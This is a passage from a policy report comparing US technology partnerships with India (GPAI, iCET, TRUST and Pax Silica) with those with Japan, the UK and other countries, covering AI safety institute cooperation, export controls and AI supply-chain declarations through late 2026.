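| New Delhi, December 2023 | GPAI | 28 countries and the EU | Positions on AI risks, access to resources and poorer countries |
| New Delhi, July 2024 | GPAI | GPAI's ministers | Merger with the OECD's AI work |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | India AI Impact Summit | 88 countries, the EU and a UN farming fund | Outcome of the fourth AI summit |

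The two forums cooperate. GPAI planned to contribute to the summit's "Trusted AI Commons" through its catalogue of tools. India also signed Pax Silica on the sidelines of the summit, but that was separate from both the summit and GPAI.

### Links with iCET and TRUST

Both countries have belonged to GPAI from the start, and both sat on its steering committee in 2024. Little else connects GPAI with their bilateral initiative.

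India's IT ministry handles GPAI, and its minister of state, Jitin Prasada, led the delegation in Belgrade, whereas the two countries' national security councils managed iCET. But IT ministry officials also attended the first iCET meeting, according to the White House's *United States and India Elevate Strategic Partnership* (2023), and the ministry's top civil servant discussed TRUST with a US official in 2026.

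The clearest textual link is the US support for India as GPAI's chair, a single sentence in the White House joint statement of June 2023. It comes in a paragraph on AI, seven paragraphs after the one on iCET, and does not connect the two. The fact sheet issued the same day, the White House's *Republic of India Official State Visit to the United States* (2023), has a section on AI but leaves GPAI out. So do the main bilateral texts that followed:

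- September 2023, with India as incoming chair: the White House's *Joint Statement by President Biden and Prime Minister Narendra Modi of India* (2023)
- November 2023, a month before the New Delhi summit: the US Department of War's *Joint Statement on the Fifth Annual India-U.S. 2+2 Ministerial Dialogue* (2023), from a meeting of foreign and defence ministers
- June 2024, sixteen days before India hosted the merger meeting: the iCET fact sheet, the White House's *The United States and India Continue to Chart an Ambitious Course* (2024)
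- September 2024, still in India's year as chair: the White House's *United States and India Continue to Expand Comprehensive and Global Strategic Partnership* (2024)
- February 2025: the joint statement that launched TRUST, on the Indian prime minister's site, PMIndia (2025)

The September 2024 fact sheet mentions the International Solar Alliance, a minerals partnership and a naval task force but not GPAI, so lack of space does not explain the omission. The closest reference in the iCET texts is the January 2023 promise to draw on "global efforts", which could include GPAI, when developing standards for trustworthy AI. GPAI's 2023 and 2024 declarations refer to the G7, the G20 and UN bodies, but never to iCET or the Quad.

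GPAI and iCET do not appear to have shared any projects or budget. GPAI's secretariat depends on OECD funds and membership fees, and Canada, France and Japan pay for the expert centres. The research grants under iCET came from US and Indian science agencies. GPAI and the Quad both work on AI in farming, but GPAI's declarations do not mention the Quad's research programme.

India pursued one aim, access to computing power, both in GPAI and directly with the United States. In GPAI it asked for fairer access for all members, and a declaration included a paragraph supporting this. It also asked the United States for US processors for itself, and in February 2026 the two countries agreed to expand trade in them.

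## US technology partnerships with Japan, the UK and others

The Biden administration also set up technology partnerships with Japan and the UK, and the Trump administration wrote new texts for both in 2025, as it did for India. The Japanese and British texts are memoranda called Technology Prosperity Deals, while the text for TRUST, the initiative with India, is part of a leaders' joint statement.

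### Japan

Biden and Yoshihide Suga, then Japan's prime minister, announced the Competitiveness and Resilience (CoRe) Partnership in Washington in April 2021, thirteen months before iCET. It covered health and climate change as well as technology. The US and Japanese governments promised $4.5 billion for secure 5G and later networks, far more money than iCET involved.

Kratsios and Japan's science and technology minister, Onoda Kimi, signed the Technology Prosperity Deal in Tokyo on 28 October 2025. The Cabinet Office of Japan's *Memorandum of Cooperation Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* covers AI, mobile networks, medicines, quantum technology, fusion and space. It cites an older research agreement between the two countries but not CoRe, much as the TRUST statement does not mention iCET. The deal took effect when it was signed, and there is no public sign that either government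 has suspended it. South Korea signed a similar deal that month, according to the White House's *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea* (2025).

### The UK

Biden and Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, issued the Atlantic Declaration in June 2023, two weeks before Modi's state visit to Washington. It covered critical technologies, supply chains, data, clean energy and defence, and the two leaders promised closer cooperation on export controls.

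The United States and the United Kingdom signed their Technology Prosperity Deal on 18 September 2025 at Chequers, the British prime minister's country house. It covers AI, nuclear energy, fusion and quantum technology, and does not mention the Atlantic Declaration. Under the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal*, the deal "becomes operative alongside substantive progress" on a separate trade agreement.

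Kirkwood (2026), in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*, writes that the technology deal fell through almost immediately over farm products, online safety rules and the Digital Services Tax, a 2 percent British levy on the UK revenues of large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that trade talks had restarted. In August, after the United States threatened 100 percent tariffs, the UK signalled that it was willing to reconsider the tax (Ventura, 2026, *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*). Late in October, Kirkwood still described the deal's revival as "partial". It is unclear whether the memorandum has ever formally taken effect.

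Technology companies announced £31 billion of investment alongside the deal, mostly in AI infrastructure, and have since abandoned some of it. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Reportedly Pulls the Plug on UK Supercomputer Unveiled During Trump's Visit* (2026), Microsoft has reportedly ended its contract for a supercomputer that the company Nscale planned to build in Essex, and the project faces delays in connecting to the grid.

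TRUST's launch statement also depended "in large part" on a US–India trade agreement, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), though it had no formal clause like the British one. Tariff disputes then held up the technology work in both cases.

### How the deals differ

| | India (TRUST) | Japan (2025 deal) | UK (2025 deal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | National security advisers, formally | Japan's Cabinet Office and the White House science office | A planned working group of ministers |
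| Main plans for AI | US-origin computing infrastructure in India | Joint research, and exports of both countries' AI products | Joint research, shared computing, and exports of both countries' AI products |
| Export controls | Access to US processors | Strict enforcement of "existing protection measures" | No clause |
| Link between AI institutes | None in the launch statement | Yes | Yes, including staff exchanges |
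| Legal force | Political statement by leaders | Not binding, and commits no money | Not binding, and commits no money |

The United States treats Japan and the UK as fellow exporters of AI. In both memoranda, the parties promise to promote sales of the "full stack", a package of chips, data centres, models and related products. This matches a July 2025 executive order directing US agencies to speed up exports of American AI technology (ISAS, 2026). Under TRUST, India's role is mainly to buy and host US equipment.

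India has mostly treated export controls as an obstacle, though it made some progress on space. According to a White House (2025) fact sheet issued two weeks before Biden left office, changes to US policy on missile technology exports would "open the door" to more licences for joint space work. Japan promised to help enforce restrictions and to strengthen them. Its memorandum never uses the term "export controls", but its "protection measures" for sensitive technologies most likely include them. The British memorandum deals with protection mainly through research security, which means preventing hostile states from obtaining sensitive work from universities and laboratories.

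### Cooperation between AI safety institutes

Japan and the UK have official links with the US government body that tests AI models. The US and British AI safety institutes signed a memorandum in April 2024 and late that year jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Japan set up its institute in February 2024 and worked with the United States to compare the two countries' guidance for AI developers.

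The Trump administration kept these links but changed their purpose. In 2025 it renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a few months after the UK renamed its own institute the AI Security Institute. The White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) says the deal "strengthens and refocuses" their partnership. The institutes are to develop better ways to measure AI models, study what the most advanced ones can do, and exchange staff. Japan's memorandum includes similar work on measurement and advanced models but no staff exchange, and it adds research on particular industries "to drive continued AI adoption". Cooperation with the UK could survive the trade dispute because the 2024 memorandum is a separate agreement and the 2025 text leaves existing agreements unchanged.

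In November 2024 the United States hosted the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco. The founding members were the European Union and nine countries, including Australia, Japan and the United States. India was the only Quad member not among them. It did not yet have an institute, but its government announced one in January 2025.

The main iCET and TRUST texts do not link the US and Indian institutes. iCET's short-lived promise on standards for trustworthy AI came closest. Officials may have worked together without announcing it, but these texts contain no arrangement with India comparable to the Japanese and British ones.

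### India's arrangements with South Korea and the UK

iCET also had an offshoot. Officials from the Indian, US and South Korean national security councils held their first trilateral technology dialogue in Seoul in March 2024. The dialogue was informal, but it brought in a leading chip-making country.

India and the UK launched their Technology Security Initiative in New Delhi in July 2024. It closely resembles iCET in that the two national security advisers coordinate it and it covers subjects including telecommunications, critical minerals, semiconductors, AI, quantum technology and biotechnology. The United States is not a party. In October 2025 Modi and the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced two joint centres under the initiative, one for telecommunications research and one for AI. TRUST has no comparable joint institution for AI.

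### Pax Silica begins without India

The United States launched Pax Silica in Washington on 12 December 2025 to cover the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. The name combines the Latin word for peace with silica, the compound that manufacturers refine into silicon for chips (The Korea Times, 2025). The Government of Lithuania's *Pax Silica Declaration* opens with general commitments to prosperity, technological progress and economic security.

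Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States signed at the launch of Pax Silica, according to The Korea Times and ITIF (2026), a US technology policy institute. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* also lists the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates as signatories, and the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* gives a total of eleven. Some of these lists may include governments that attended but did not sign.

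India, still in a tariff dispute with the United States, was not there. The dispute eased in February 2026, when Trump cut the main tariff on Indian goods from 25 to 18 percent and dropped a further 25 percent imposed over Russian oil (Newsday). On 20 February Krishnan, Gor and Helberg signed the declaration in New Delhi, along with a bilateral addendum called the India–US AI Opportunity Partnership, according to PIO TV's *India-US Ai Opportunity Partnership After India Joins Pax Silica Initiative*.

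Indian commentators were unsure what kind of group India had joined in Pax Silica. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that the popular press presented it as a semiconductor group, while others called it a "club" whose members could control chokepoints in the chip supply chain.

### What the addendum commits India to

In their clearest commitment, India and the United States pledge to adopt rules that encourage innovation and investment in AI, and to make it easier for companies to test and expand their products. They also say that a significant risk is "not the advancement of AI, but the failure to lead it".

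The other commitments are less specific. The two governments plan to do joint research on energy, minerals and semiconductors, and to make cross-border venture capital, data centre investment and access to AI processors easier. The long extracts in IANS's *US, India bet big on AI, reject fear politics* contain no budget, deadline or named project. India has therefore accepted a direction for its AI policy without committing to a specific legal change.

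The addendum refers to TRUST by name and presents itself as following the vision that Trump and Modi set out there. Its lines on "next-generation data centres" and on "development and access to compute and processors for AI" closely follow TRUST's wording in the February 2025 joint statement, published on narendramodi.in. These textual links are firmer than any between TRUST and the Quad or GPAI. However, IANS and NDTV both describe the addendum in detail, and neither mentions TRUST's AI infrastructure roadmap.

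The signatures also suggest that responsibility for the work is shifting. The national security advisers formally steer TRUST, but Krishnan's IT ministry signed for India and Helberg's part of the State Department signed for the United States.

### From Washington to San Francisco

Pax Silica held its second summit in Washington on 25 June 2026. Ten more countries signed the declaration that week, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), and the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) reports that the EU did too. The summit also produced a separate Joint Statement on AI Opportunity, which favours pro-growth AI policies over strict regulation. It is a different document from India's similarly named addendum, but it applies much the same approach to a larger group.

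| Text | Date | Who signed | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration | December 2025 | 7 countries at first, 25 signatories by August 2026 | Secure supply chains for AI |
| India–US AI Opportunity Partnership | February 2026 | India and the United States | Regulation, infrastructure and investment |
| Joint Statement on AI Opportunity | June 2026 | 35 countries | Pro-growth AI policy |
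| San Francisco Declaration | November 2026 | 10 countries at first | Protection of technology and infrastructure |

At the summit Krishnan argued that countries should not depend too heavily on "any one geography or any one source of supply" (South Asian Herald (2026)). This principle applies to US suppliers as well as to China, the usual worry. The same month, the US Commerce Department had made Anthropic cut off all foreign nationals from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A State Department representative told The National (2026) that promoting US technology and protecting it were "not mutually exclusive".

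The San Francisco Declaration, which Helberg's guests signed at a retreat in mid-November, deals more directly with protection. The signatories were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the UK. They promised to coordinate against economic coercion and to protect both sensitive technology and infrastructure such as ports, energy systems and communications networks (Maxwell (2026), in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF*). They plan five working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, security hubs and AI resilience.

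They also want a joint list of critical technologies that need more protection, according to Business Standard's *India signs US-led Pax Silica declaration to secure AI supply chains* (2026). The list could change India's position on export controls, since India would help decide which technologies a group of countries should protect, a role closer to Japan's.

### Main framework or another layer?

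Pax Silica is arguably the main framework for US technology partnerships. It includes India, Japan, South Korea and the UK, which are all the countries whose bilateral arrangements are discussed here. In a statement signed the day before the launch and published by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, Japan and the US said they would work with other partners through Pax Silica. Quad ministers have also endorsed it. Raja Mohan (2026), in *India and the United States*, thinks that joining Pax Silica and signing the addendum helped India renew technology ties with the US after the "turbulence of 2025".

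Pax Silica is also more active than related partnerships. Hindustan Times' *US Under Secretary Helberg to visit India to advance Pax Silica* (2026) reported on 2 December that Helberg was due to visit India to advance the initiative, which covers minerals, chips, computing, transport, energy and data centres. Much of this overlaps with TRUST.

Some commentators question whether Pax Silica will produce results. The Strategist's *Pax Silica can reshape supply chains for greater economic security* asks whether it will become "another well-intentioned declaration", while ORF America's *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps* takes the position stated in its title. The United States already had other programmes for the same supply chains. In 2024, for instance, the State Department partnered with India's semiconductor agency through a US fund for technology security (White House,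 2024).

The San Francisco plans include a proposed $250 million fund and a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama, but it is still unclear how governments will finance and monitor the plans, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026).

Pax Silica has opponents as well as sceptics. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published by China's Science and Technology Daily, accuses the signatories of building "an exclusive small circle". Maxwell reports that more than 70 organisations in the Philippines have joined a campaign against a planned industrial hub, which they say could strain water and electricity supplies and displace hundreds of Indigenous Ayta people.

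On balance, Pax Silica is becoming the main framework for AI hardware and supply chains, where it has the most members and the most active officials. It has not replaced bilateral partnerships in defence, space or scientific research, and the AI safety institutes cooperate through separate agreements.

US domestic policy may matter more to India than which framework its officials use. On 20 November 2026, days after the San Francisco signing, Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on companies that build data centres in other countries. *Trump Threatens to Tax Tech Firms That Build Data Centers* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reports that he gave no details and had not yet discussed the tax with his staff. Such a tax would discourage the data centre investment that both TRUST and the addendum promise.
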